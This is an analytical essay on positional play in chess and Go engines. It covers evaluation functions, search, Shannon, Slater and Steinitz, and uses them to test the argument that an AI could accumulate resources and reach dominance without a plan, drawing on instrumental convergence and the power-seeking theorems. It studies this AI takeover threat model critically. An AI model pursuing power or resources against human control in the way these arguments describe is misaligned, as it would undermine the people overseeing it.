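# Positional play in chess and Go engines as a model of building advantage without a plan

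## What positional play is and what is inferred from it

In chess and Go, two players take turns and both see the whole board. Positional play means choosing moves that improve lasting features of a position, such as piece activity, pawn structure or influence over open areas, rather than moves that win something by force. Strong players of both games often make such moves, shifting a chess piece to a better square or placing a Go stone facing an empty part of the board, though the benefit may come fifty moves later or not at all. Its counterpart is tactics, the move-by-move handling of threats and captures.

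Writers on the risks of advanced AI often use chess programs to explain how a machine could defeat people. Positional play suggests a more specific argument, that an AI could gather resources and options in the world step by step without a worked-out plan for taking control.

### A positional advantage in chess

A chess player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent has no legal way to escape. Beginners learn to count the other pieces on a rough scale in which a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and the queen 9. A positional advantage does not appear in this count, so two players can have the same pieces left while one has a much better position.

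A knight on an outpost is the textbook example of a positional advantage. An outpost is an advanced square that a player's own pawn protects and that no enemy pawn can attack. Pawns never move backwards, and they capture only one square diagonally ahead, so once the enemy pawns on the neighbouring files (columns) have disappeared or advanced too far, no pawn can ever drive the knight away. A rook can attack the knight, but if it captures, the protecting pawn recaptures, and the opponent has given up a piece worth 5 points for one worth 3. The opponent's practical remedy is to exchange a knight or bishop for it, but a bishop stays on squares of one colour all game and may be on the wrong colour.

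In a 2001 game between grandmasters Viswanathan Anand and Vassily Ivanchuk, White had such a knight on c4. Black had no pawn on the d-file, and Black's b-pawn had advanced too far to attack c4. The knight defended a white pawn and attacked a square in Black's half of the board, but it threatened no immediate win. A player with a knight like this may later win by attacking the king, by capturing a weak pawn or because the opponent runs short of good moves, and doesn't need to know which when placing the knight.

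### A positional advantage in Go

Go players place black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones do not move. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins the game by surrounding more territory than the opponent.

Go games usually begin in the corners, where two edges of the board help enclose territory. Many players open with a stone on the fourth line from each edge. That stone does not secure the corner, because the opponent can invade behind it and build a small group that is safe from capture and holds a little territory. While the invader makes the group safe, the first player builds a wall of stones outside it, facing the side and centre of the board.

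The wall is valuable even though it encloses nothing yet, because it needs no further defence and affects any fighting nearby. If one of its owner's groups gets into trouble, it can run towards the wall and connect to it. If the opponent invades, the owner can drive the invading stones against the wall, and even when they escape, the chase tends to yield territory elsewhere. Players do better to use such a wall from a distance, and they consider it a mistake to fence off the area directly in front of it, since that area would probably have become theirs anyway.

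The knight and the wall are lasting advantages that help in many different continuations of the game, so a player can value them before knowing which continuation will occur. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world chess champion, built a doctrine on collecting such advantages, but how masters actually choose their moves is a separate question.

### How engines choose moves

An engine is a strong game-playing program. Most engines rely on search, which means they examine possible future moves and replies before choosing a move. The number of sequences grows very fast. If each side has thirty legal moves on every turn, two moves by each player make 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. No engine can search from the opening of a chess or Go game to every possible ending.

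Engines therefore need an evaluation function, a rule or network that gives a position a score without playing it out. A simple one for chess has the form

score = material balance + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where each f measures a feature such as an outpost or a weak pawn, and each w is a weight in fractions of a pawn. Programmers find good weights largely by experiment: they change the function, let the engine play and see whether its results improve. The engine searches some number of moves ahead, scores the positions where it stops, and works back on the assumption that each side picks the move that is best for itself.

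Neural networks can do much of this work. A value network estimates the expected result from a position, and a policy network estimates which moves are likely to be best. Both can learn from self-play, in which the program plays many games against itself. Training adjusts the value network to better predict the results of those games and the policy network to favour the moves that worked well. The value network's score for a single position therefore reflects the results of a very large number of games.

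Monte Carlo tree search combines the two networks. The engine repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves that the policy network rates highly, that have scored well so far or that it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, the value network scores it, and the engine averages that score into every move along the line. After perhaps thousands of repetitions, it plays the move it has tried most often. The name comes from earlier programs, which scored a position by playing random games from it to the end.

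The Elo scale measures playing strength. A player rated D points above an opponent should score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. That is about 76 percent for a lead of 200 points and 91 percent for a lead of 400. The online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives Stockfish, a leading chess engine, a rating of 3700 and puts the human record at 2882. The formula gives Stockfish an expected score of about 99 percent across that gap, but only as a rough guide, because ratings from different pools of players are not directly comparable.

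### Three senses of "plan-free"

People who call a player's moves "plan-free" can mean any of three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

In the narrowest sense, a player acts without a plan if it does no explicit search when choosing a move. A program that scores each legal move with a network and plays the top one fits this definition. This is easy to verify because the programmer knows whether the program builds a tree of future moves.

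It is much harder to show that a player uses no internal look-ahead. A network that runs without search code may still have learned to represent where the pieces will stand two or three moves later. Strong results without search don't show whether it has, and only examining its internal workings can settle the question.

In the remaining sense, a plan is a commitment to a particular way of winning. A player may calculate a great deal without such a commitment. An engine that chooses afresh on every move can prepare an attack on the king, then head for a simplified ending three moves later if the scores have changed. A human player may settle on an attack early and stick to it for twenty moves while calculating very little.

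Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. Stockfish's wins, for instance, cannot support a claim about play without search, because the essay on Stockfish describes it as relying heavily on deep search rather than on subtle long-term evaluation. At most, its games show that a player can win without following one fixed route, and establishing even that requires analyzing the games, not just the results.

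### The argument from games to AI

Set out in steps, the inference is as follows.

1. Strong players win by accumulating small advantages without knowing the path to victory.
2. Resources and options in the world are like such advantages.
3. So an AI could reach a dominant position without a detailed plan.

The published texts discussed here come close to this inference but do not fully make it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) write in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that a person facing a far stronger chess program cannot predict its next move but can predict with great confidence how the game will end. Similarly, they argue, people may be unable to foresee in detail what a highly capable AI will do and still expect it to preserve itself and amass resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the point about chess earlier, in "Belief in Intelligence".

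In this comparison, the observer does not know the path, but the first premise depends on whether the player knows it. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, comes a little closer to addressing this. It explains that the rules of chess determine every possible game, but that neither people nor Stockfish can survey all the consequences. This is true, but it shows only that the engine's foresight is incomplete. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, compares future AI to a chess program that aims for checkmate through "choices, calculations and even plans", which is nearly the opposite of playing without a plan. The forum post *The way AGI wins could look very stupid* predicts a strategy that works but looks foolish to people, so it also assumes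 that the AI has a strategy.

The first premise requires that the advantages contribute to the wins. If an engine wins mainly because it calculates tactics better than its opponent, its well-placed knights may be incidental. The engine's score must also be right often enough, including in positions unlike those on which it learned, and the player must be able to convert an advantage into a win. A player may collect advantages for forty moves without a plan and then need exact calculation to finish the game. The phrase "without knowing the path" must also keep one meaning throughout. The premise is most plausible if the phrase means that the player has not committed to a particular way of winning, and much more doubtful if it means that the player has no information about future moves.

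The second premise requires that resources, like the outpost, last, help in many possible futures and are hard for others to take away. The usual support for this is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. As reproduced on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the thesis is that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so a broad range of agents will probably pursue them. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* quotes Bostrom's extreme case of an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of a number, and which would still often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources.

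Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalized part of this idea. Their model divides the world into regions, and the agent uses resources to act in them. Suppose one region doesn't affect the agent's utility, and extracting resources there returns at least as much as it uses and makes a better outcome possible elsewhere. They prove that every optimal strategy then includes extracting something from that region. In their toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to flip a 0 to a 1 in a region where 1s increase its utility. As long as there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, it destroys all the bits, or all but one, in the region that doesn't affect its utility.

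This supports the claim that resources are useful for many ends, but not the claim that an agent would gather them without a plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define their agent as one that picks the best complete strategy out of all feasible ones, which is the most detailed plan possible. They note that the model cannot show when an agent with limited reasoning power would begin to behave like this, and that it handles other agents only if the first agent can already predict the outcome of its actions in their presence. Resources in the model are also never a burden, whereas a chess player's own pawn can block a bishop, and Go stones crowded together waste moves. Outside games, a growing stockpile might alarm other people and provoke them to act.

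Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, treats the real world as "an extremely complicated game". If a very capable player must choose at the start between gathering more resources later and never gathering any more, an onlooker can guess the choice without understanding the game. The article limits this claim in ways that also apply to chess. A strong program usually protects its pawns, but it has no separate drive to do so, and it gives one up as soon as that makes checkmate more likely. A player may also pass up a useful resource because there is a better way to reach the same end. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but so will one for $400. "Acquire resources" is therefore a safer prediction than any particular way of acquiring them, and a player still has to judge which gains are worth what it must give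 up for them.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion follows only if a chain of small improvements can lead all the way to dominance. If the AI must give up a great deal at some stage along the way, a system that only ever takes the next improvement will stop short. The AI must also gain advantage faster than everyone else can respond. A post on the blog Windows on Theory objects that people can use AI tools too, which a human chess player is not allowed to do.

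The Arbital article describes how an AI might come to seek resources without reasoning about why they are useful. If programmers give a system more computing power, it then does better at its goals, and training reinforces the behaviour that went with the improvement, the system could end up seeking computing power much as a deliberate planner would. The article offers this as a possibility and reports no experiment. Self-play teaches an engine to value an outpost in a similar way, but with the large difference that the engine learns from millions of games that have a definite end and result.

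## Theory: when a good score can replace a plan

In some simple games, a player can choose perfect moves by judging only the position each move leaves. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can judge a position by writing the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and counting the 1s in each column. The player about to move will lose against correct play if every count is even, and can win otherwise. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column has a single 1, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of 3. That leaves 001, 100 and 101, with an even count in every column. Any reply makes at least one count odd, and the first player can then make them all even again.

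Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) uses Nim to explain the ideal for a chess computer, an exact score for every position. If both sides play perfectly, every chess position P is won for White, drawn or won for Black. Let f(P) be +1, 0 or −1 accordingly. A machine that could calculate f and always moved to the position with the best value would never turn a won position into a drawn or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one. It would need no search and no plan for how to win.

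### Exact scores

Chess has no known shortcut like the one for Nim, but the exact value of a position follows from the values one move later. The rule is called minimax:

V(P) = the highest V among the positions White can move to, if it is White's turn
V(P) = the lowest V among the positions Black can move to, if it is Black's turn

The rules of chess give the values of finished games, and all other values follow by working backwards. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, does the same for a single decision-maker who faces chance instead of an opponent:

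V*(s) = R(s) + γ · max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′)

Here s is the present state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In both equations, the next step's values contain everything the player needs to know about the more distant future, and in this sense a score can replace a plan.

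However, somebody has to find the values first. Shannon estimated that a program working through every possible chess game of forty moves a side would have to calculate 10¹²⁰ variations. At one variation per microsecond, it would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. An exact score would therefore summarize an enormous amount of planning. Even in Nim, someone had to prove that the counting rule works in every position.

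The online chess site Lichess explains, in its account of how it measures accuracy, that a player can't improve their winning chances by making a good move, because if the good move was available, the position was already that good. With exact scores, a player's own moves can only preserve the position's value or lower it. The value rises only when the opponent makes a mistake, so it never rises against a perfect opponent. When a strong player seems to accumulate small advantages over forty moves, either the opponent has been making small errors or the earlier estimates were too low.

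### Making progress in a won position

In a won position, several moves may keep the win, and if they all score +1, a player can't use the score to choose between them. This doesn't matter in Nim, because the piles shrink on every turn. In chess, a player with a king and rook against a lone king can move the rook back and forth forever without making progress, even though every position along the way is a theoretical win.

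Shannon's definition of a position avoids this problem by including the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. The rules allow a draw after fifty moves without either, so once the count is high enough, a wasted move turns the win into a draw and f drops to 0. A score that ignores the count does not penalize the delay.

Another solution is to include the distance to the win in the score. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, a win ten moves away is worth about 0.90 and one fifty moves away about 0.61. Stockfish does something similar for endings covered by tablebases, databases of exactly solved positions. When it finds a forced route to a tablebase win, it reports 200.00 pawns minus 0.01 for each half-move on the way, so a score of 199.50 means the tablebase win is fifty half-moves away.

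Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into the problem when they trained networks to predict Stockfish's scores in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They assigned a win percentage of 100 to every position in which Stockfish had found a forced mate, however long, so a mate in two and a mate in twenty got the same label.

### One wrong score

A small example shows how errors arise and how search can remove them. White has three moves, Black has two replies to each, and the game then ends. A win for White counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a win for Black as −1.

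| White's move | Result after Black's reply 1 | Result after Black's reply 2 | Exact value | Score with one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | +1 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |

Black picks the reply that is worse for White, so each exact value is the lower of the two results. A player with exact values plays B and draws. Suppose the evaluation function scores C at +0.5, perhaps because White captures a queen there and the function does not account for Black's mating reply. A player who trusts that score picks C and loses, while one who searches a half-move deeper finds the −1 and plays B instead.

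The correction works because the scores one step deeper are right. If the function also gave +0.5 to the position after Black's mating reply, a search that stopped there would still choose C. In some positions, such as a fortress, the same mistake can recur at every depth the engine reaches. Searching more positions can also introduce errors, because a player who takes the highest of thirty slightly inaccurate scores will tend to pick one that is too high.

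If every score is within ε of the exact value, the move with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best move, because the best move may be scored ε too low and the chosen move ε too high. Over n moves, the total drop in value is at most 2nε. On a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1, errors of 0.01 could lower the value of the position by up to 0.8 over forty moves, if they led to the worst possible choice every time. An error that raises all the scores equally has no effect, because only their order affects the choice. A player without a plan therefore needs scores that rank the available moves correctly most of the time, even if they are wrong about how well the game is going.

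### Shannon's evaluation and the horizon

Since exact values were out of reach, Shannon proposed an approximate score combined with limited search. His example was

f(P) = material balance − 0.5 × (White's weak pawns − Black's) + 0.1 × (White's mobility − Black's) + …

The material balance uses the usual piece values, plus 200 for the king so that checkmate outweighs everything else. Weak pawns are doubled (on the same file as another friendly pawn), backward (behind the pawns on neighbouring files) or isolated (with no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file). Mobility is the number of legal moves. Ten extra legal moves or two fewer weak pawns are worth as much as one pawn. Shannon called the smaller weights rough estimates and added that chess principles have only "a kind of statistical validity", with exceptions to almost all of them.

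In an appendix, he divided the work between the score and the search. The score should cover advantages likely to last longer than the variations the machine calculates, such as a knight on an outpost, and the search should handle the more violent tactics. On this account, positional judgement replaces calculation that the machine cannot do, so an engine able to search to the end of every game would not need it.

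The simplest version of Shannon's machine would examine every variation to a fixed depth. He expected it to play badly. Three moves for each side already produce about a billion positions, which would take more than sixteen minutes to evaluate at a microsecond each. The machine would also stop at the fixed depth even in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the score would show White a queen ahead.

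Programmers call a related problem the horizon effect. Suppose an engine searches four half-moves ahead and will lose a trapped bishop on the fourth. It can delay that loss until the sixth half-move, beyond the reach of its search, by first offering a pawn with a threat that the opponent must answer. The score then includes the loss of the pawn but not the bishop, so the engine gives up the pawn and later loses the bishop as well.

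Shannon's remedy was to follow forcing variations until the position became quiet, within a limit of perhaps ten moves, and to skip variations that looked pointless. Modern engines are much more selective. According to Stockfish's developers, version 15.1 considers only about 1.5 moves per half-move on average when it reaches a nominal depth of 50 half-moves. It discards more than 90 percent of the possibilities and sometimes misses a short mate that a plain exhaustive search would have found. Even a search this deep therefore depends on judgements about which moves to examine.

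Shannon also noticed that an engine's style depends on the balance between score and search. Giving positional weaknesses large weights makes it play positionally, and examining forced variations more intensively makes it look for combinations. Either change can make the engine stronger, which raises the question of how far one can make up for the other.

### Trading search for evaluation

Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that allows a rough comparison. They entered three versions each of AlphaZero, an engine DeepMind trained through self-play, and Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on the same approach. One version chose moves with the policy network alone, another with the value network alone, and the third with 400 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search. Each pair of players met 400 times.

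| Engine | Policy network only | Value network only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Better evaluation can replace some search. Leela's value network without search was rated only 52 points below AlphaZero with search. At that gap, AlphaZero should score about 57 percent. But search remained almost as useful when the evaluation improved. It added 478 points to the rating of AlphaZero's value network and 440 points to the rating of Leela's. A player with a 440-point lead should score about 93 percent.

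The results look different on chess puzzles, where search raised AlphaZero's success rate from 82.0 to 95.6 percent and Leela's from 95.9 to 99.6 percent, so the stronger network had much less to gain. A puzzle has a short solution that the player must find exactly, whereas a full game offers many chances to make small mistakes, so the extra accuracy from search can add up.

The tournament tested only one amount of search for each network, so these figures do not show in general how much search a better score can replace. Ruoss and colleagues also caution that the engines differ in their training and in the information they receive about earlier moves. The safest comparison is between a network with search and the same network without it.

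How an engine spends its search time also affects its strength. Stockfish reached a rating of 2711 when it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move separately, and 2935 when it spent 1.5 seconds on one search of the whole position. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so the total time was roughly the same.

### What a score is worth

Engines give their scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and Lichess converts these into winning chances with a formula that simplifies to

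win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

For an advantage of 100 centipawns, the exponent is −0.368, e^−0.368 is 0.692, and 100/1.692 is about 59 percent. An advantage of 50 gives about 55 percent, 300 gives 75 and 900 gives 96. The first pawn of advantage adds 9 percentage points, while going from 800 to 900 centipawns adds less than 2. As Lichess points out, losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in an equal game but nearly irrelevant in one already decided.

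The choice of scale affects an engine that averages scores, but not minimax, which only compares them. If one line leads equally often to +900 and to 0, and another always leads to +400, the first has the higher average in centipawns, 450 to 400, but the second has the higher average winning chances, 81 percent to 73. An engine that averages winning chances will therefore often choose a secure small advantage over the possibility of a large one, which may help explain moves that seem modest to people.

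The formula also depends on who plays the rest of the game. Lichess based it on players rated 2300 on its own site. The blogger jk_182, in *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, analysed about 4,500 recent games, keeping those in which at least one player was rated above 2500 and the two ratings were less than 50 points apart. These stronger players scored more points from the same advantages. The best-fitting constant for a curve of the same form was 0.007545, about twice the Lichess figure. With this constant, a one-pawn advantage gives 68 percent instead of 59. The curve overestimated the score from about three pawns upwards, so the blogger preferred a different shape there.

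Stockfish's developers calibrate its scale on games the engine plays against itself. A score of +1.00 means that the side with the advantage wins half its games, and 0.00 means that nearly every game ends in a draw. The value of a one-pawn advantage therefore depends on the people or programs that play on from it. A score is a prediction that depends partly on skill at turning an advantage into a win, so a weaker player who uses a strong engine's evaluation function may collect advantages they cannot use.

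### Are positional advantages options?

A lasting advantage may help before anyone knows how to use it because it gives its owner more options. An extra legal move doesn't lower the exact value of a position for the player who has it, because that player can decline it. Shannon used this idea to prove that White could get at least a draw if the rules of chess allowed players to pass, which nobody has proved for ordinary chess. If White had a winning first move, White could play it. If not, White could pass, and Black would face the mirror image of the same position and have no winning move either.

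A simple calculation shows that each extra option helps a player, but by less than the one before. Suppose each available outcome has a value drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the player sees the values before choosing. With one outcome, the player can expect 1/2. With two, the expected value of the better one is 2/3, and with three, the expected value of the best is 3/4. These gains depend on the player being able to tell which outcome is best when the time comes, because a player who chose blindly would expect 1/2 however many options there were.

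Game records can test whether having more options goes with winning. In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, the psychiatrist Eliot Slater (1950) used games from major tournaments and matches between 1914 and the 1930s. He scored each type of position as (w − b)/(w + d + b), where w, d and b are the numbers of white wins, draws and black wins that followed. A one-pawn lead at move 20 was worth +0.27 if White had it and −0.21 if Black did. But one side had gained material by then in only 98 of 350 master games, so a machine that looked only at material would have had little to guide it for the first twenty moves.

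Slater therefore turned to 380 games in which neither side was ahead in material at move 20. He measured White's advantage in mobility, M, on a scale from −1 to +1 and found a nearly straight relationship:

f(P) = 0.086 + 1.658M

With equal mobility, White still has a small advantage. An M of 0.1 gives a value of 0.25, almost as much as an extra pawn. The line can hold only for moderate differences, since it passes +1, the highest possible value, when M reaches 0.55.

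Mobility was useful but far from reliable for predicting results. Random guessing produced 89 points of misclassification per hundred games on Slater's measure. Ranking the games by mobility reduced this to 63, and adding material reduced it to 55. Slater called the efficiency "rather low", though he attributed part of the error to the players, who sometimes lost drawn positions or failed to win won ones. Using games annotated by world champion Alexander Alekhine, Slater estimated that such mistakes accounted for about 40 points of misclassification.

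The statistics also don't establish whether mobility causes wins. A stronger player may gain mobility and win because of greater skill, with the mobility itself contributing little to the win. Slater's best argument for a causal link was that checkmate leaves the opponent without a legal move. But stalemate does too, and it is a draw. A player's prospects depend on which moves are available, and the number of moves is only a rough substitute for that.

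Slater ended by speculating that many other contests, "from draughts to war", might depend on a difference in mobility. This is close to the premise that resources and options in the world resemble advantages in a game, although all his data came from chess.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and its chances of reaching each next state depend only on its present state and action. Each state has a reward. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. They ask what optimal policies have in common across different rewards in the same environment.

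In a simple example, a robot must go left or right. If it goes left, it shuts down permanently. If it goes right, it enters a hallway with two rooms and can stay in either one forever. Only the average reward over the long run counts. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be distributed among shutdown and the two rooms in six ways. The robot should go right in the four cases where a room gets the 3, and left in the two where shutdown gets it. The same proportion holds for any three different numbers. With ten rooms, going right would be optimal in ten cases out of eleven.

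The theorem generalizes this count. Suppose the lasting outcomes available in one direction include a copy, with states relabelled, of those available in the other, and the two sets do not overlap. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Since shutdown usually counts as a single outcome with no way out, optimal policies tend to avoid it. In Turner and colleagues' version of Pac-Man without its normal scoring, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, because a living player can reach thousands of outcomes that a dead one cannot.

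Turner and colleagues also define a measure of power:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is an average over possible reward functions. V* is the most the agent could earn from state s under each of them, and subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in that state. The factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, the robot's power is 1/2 after shutdown and 2/3 in the hallway, the same values as for one option and two options.

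Even in this model, choosing the state with more power can be a mistake. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The agent can settle in any of three places by going through the first state, but it can reach two of them sooner through the second, so the first is a detour for two-thirds of reward functions. A chess player makes the same kind of mistake by playing one more improving move when the attack is ready.

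The theorem concerns optimal policies in a known environment. An optimal policy comes from solving the Bellman equation for every state, so the planning has in effect already been done. Benson-Tilsen and Soares made a similar assumption when they gave their agent the best of all feasible strategies. Neither result describes a player who gathers options because it cannot work out the future. A positional player knows that its goal is to win, but does not know which route will lead there. In the theorem, the agent knows the routes perfectly, though an observer may not know its goal.

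In an appendix, Turner and colleagues show that their measure of power can count outcomes an agent has little chance of reaching. In principle, a person could choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that they have the power to win the lottery. The paper's formal example has a state with three lasting outcomes, two of which the agent can reach only by finding a single correct action among an astronomically large number. The measure counts all three, although an agent with limited knowledge would do better in a neighbouring state with only two outcomes, both easy to find. Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of power relative to the best policies an agent knows, which is closer to what a chess player means by a useful option. They also caution that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, since real tasks are rarely fully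 observable and learned policies are rarely optimal.

A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), relaxes the requirement of optimality. It considers any procedure whose choice depends on an adjustable setting. In one of its examples, the procedure chooses A if the setting is 1 and B if it is any number from 2 to 6. The procedure has no goals and makes no predictions, yet five of the six settings produce B. More generally, if changing the settings can redirect a procedure towards a larger set of outcomes, most settings will lead there. The result does not apply to a procedure that picks A regardless of its setting, because that procedure is not retargetable.

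This result comes closer to power-seeking without a plan, but its generality comes from counting settings. Developers don't choose a trained system's settings at random, and most ways of rearranging them may never occur in practice. The result also concerns where procedures end up, and does not show that an unplanned series of small gains would get them there.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) objects that the earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's goals and surroundings. He replaces the Markov model with finite decision trees, which can represent a much wider range of situations, and allows any ranking of the final outcomes. He still assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he also proves that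 no suitable definition of power can rank every pair of options, so knowing only that an agent wants power is often not enough to predict which option it will take.

Chess players constantly face such choices. One move may give a knight an outpost while another opens a file for a rook, and neither set of possibilities contains the other. Counting options doesn't show which move is better, so the player needs an evaluation function that reflects the goal of the game. Tarsney argues that power becomes a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute control. His result is therefore more informative about an opportunity to take over than about the many small steps that might lead to one, on which the argument from positional play depends.

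Another philosopher, Thorstad (2026), distinguishes three claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish the strongest claim. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The gap between these claims is hard to see in chess because an engine has only one goal and can sacrifice anything for it. An AI system with several goals might value an additional resource but not take it.

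## How human experts choose moves

Long before chess engines had evaluation functions, chess masters wrote down rules for judging positions they could not calculate to the end. In *The Modern Chess Instructor* (1889), Steinitz described the best play as steady development of the pieces, attention to the balance of forces all over the board and "the accumulation of small advantages". He called capturing the enemy king "the ultimate but not the first object of the game".

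Earlier masters often gave up pawns or pieces to attack the king from the opening. Steinitz argued that such sacrifices usually work only because the defender makes a mistake. With best play on both sides, the game should end in a draw. The first move is worth less than a pawn, so a master who gives up a pawn and cannot soon regain it risks losing.

A weak square in the opponent's position, such as an outpost, is one of the advantages Steinitz had in mind. A piece there gives the player time to bring up more forces or to free other pieces for an attack elsewhere. The square may also be valuable much later, when few pieces remain.

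Steinitz's piece values were close to the usual ones, and he rated a king working with one defended pawn as about equal to a rook. He wrote that knowing such principles "very often enables the player to dispense with analysis", or at least helps the player analyze.

He did not think principles could fully replace calculation. A player can often win in several ways, but just as often needs exact calculation to be sure of a plan. He advised students to work through three or four chess problems a day. He also thought stopping an opponent's combination (a forcing sequence, usually with a sacrifice) could require looking further ahead than planning one. A modest defensive move may therefore depend on a lot of calculation that is never played out on the board.

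### Must the player with the advantage attack?

Exeter Chess Club's *The Theory of Steinitz* reproduces the historian David Hooper's seven-point summary of Steinitz's theory. The game begins in balance, correct play preserves the balance, and a player can win only after the opponent makes an error. This agrees with the minimax rule, under which a player's own moves can never raise the exact value of a position. An attack from a balanced position should fail against correct defence. The last point is that a player who has a sufficient advantage must attack, or the advantage will disappear.

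Hooper could not find that duty in Steinitz's works. It comes from Emanuel Lasker, who took the world title from Steinitz in 1894 and explained the theory in his *Manual of Chess* (1925). If the duty were Steinitz's own, it would count against calling his theory plan-free.

Historians disagree about how much of the rest is also Lasker's. The Australian master Cecil Purdy argued in 1978 that Lasker had invented most of the theory and modestly credited it to Steinitz. Winter's *Steinitz, Lasker, Potter and 'Modern Chess'* (1988) reprints evidence on both sides. Steinitz claimed in 1890 that "the principles" and "the modern school", as his book developed them, were his alone. Lasker's own 1901 summary makes three points, none of them a duty to attack: the starting position is balanced, a player should not attack without a tangible advantage, and the attack should aim at weak points. According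 to New In Chess' *The Constitution of Chess* (2023), Lasker and the later champion Max Euwe wrote at length about Steinitz's theory without ever quoting him.

In passages from his *Manual* quoted in Exeter Chess Club's *Strategy and Tactics*, Lasker tells the player to ignore violent combinations at first and accumulate small advantages. Only then should the player search for a combination, with full force, "because then the combination must exist, however deeply hidden". Until that search begins, the player has no particular route to victory in mind.

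Whether a player has to hurry depends on the kind of advantage. If one side has brought out three more pieces than the other, the lead will vanish once the opponent gets a few quiet moves to catch up, but a knight on an outpost may still be there twenty moves later.

Purdy objected that winning combinations also occur in balanced positions. One of his examples was a game Lasker lost to José Raúl Capablanca in their 1921 match. Lasker captured a knight on d5 with a bishop, and the master Gyula Breyer later pointed out a much stronger capture on f6. A player who searched for combinations only after gaining an advantage would miss such chances. Purdy advised players to look for the best move and not worry too much about who stood better.

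People often cite Steinitz's victory over Johannes Zukertort in the 1886 world championship match as evidence for the theory. Lasker wrote that Zukertort searched for combinations in positions that had none, while Steinitz found sound plans at the board. New In Chess says it is a caricature to present the match, as is usually done, as an old-fashioned attacker losing to a modern positional player, because Zukertort's own play was very modern. The match is therefore poor evidence that one method beats the other.

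### From small advantages to a win

Lasker's games show how an expert can play without a fixed route. *John Nunn's Chess Course* describes one in which Lasker, as White, manoeuvred for several moves without result. By move 34 the position was almost the same as after move 27, so he tried something else. He attacked two pawns with his queen, so Black had to either make a defensive pawn move or let White advance a pawn. Black tried to avoid the defensive move, but a few moves later had conceded both. Lasker did not need to know in advance which manoeuvre would work, because the failed one had not worsened his position.

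Anatoly Karpov's win against the German grandmaster Wolfgang Unzicker at the 1974 Chess Olympiad in Nice is a longer example. Karpov, playing White, first gained space. By move 16, his pawns on b4 and d5 left Black's pieces, especially a knight on b7, with few useful squares.

A pawn exchange had opened the a-file, and both players brought rooks to it. A cramped player usually welcomes exchanges, because fewer pieces then share the available squares. On move 24 Karpov prevented the exchange of rooks by placing a bishop on a7, directly in front of Black's rook. One of his rooks protected the bishop, so Black could capture it only by giving up a rook. Karpov then lined up both rooks behind the bishop. He could open the file whenever he liked by moving the bishop away, and Black had to stay ready for that.

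Karpov now turned to the other side of the board and advanced a pawn to f5. Black's pawns went to g5 and h6, where they could no longer guard g6 or h5. Black's bishop on f7 was the piece best placed to cover those two squares, so Karpov brought his other bishop to h5 and exchanged it for Black's on move 41. He then moved his queen to h5 and on to g6. Black resigned on move 44, although each side had lost only one pawn and one bishop in the whole game.

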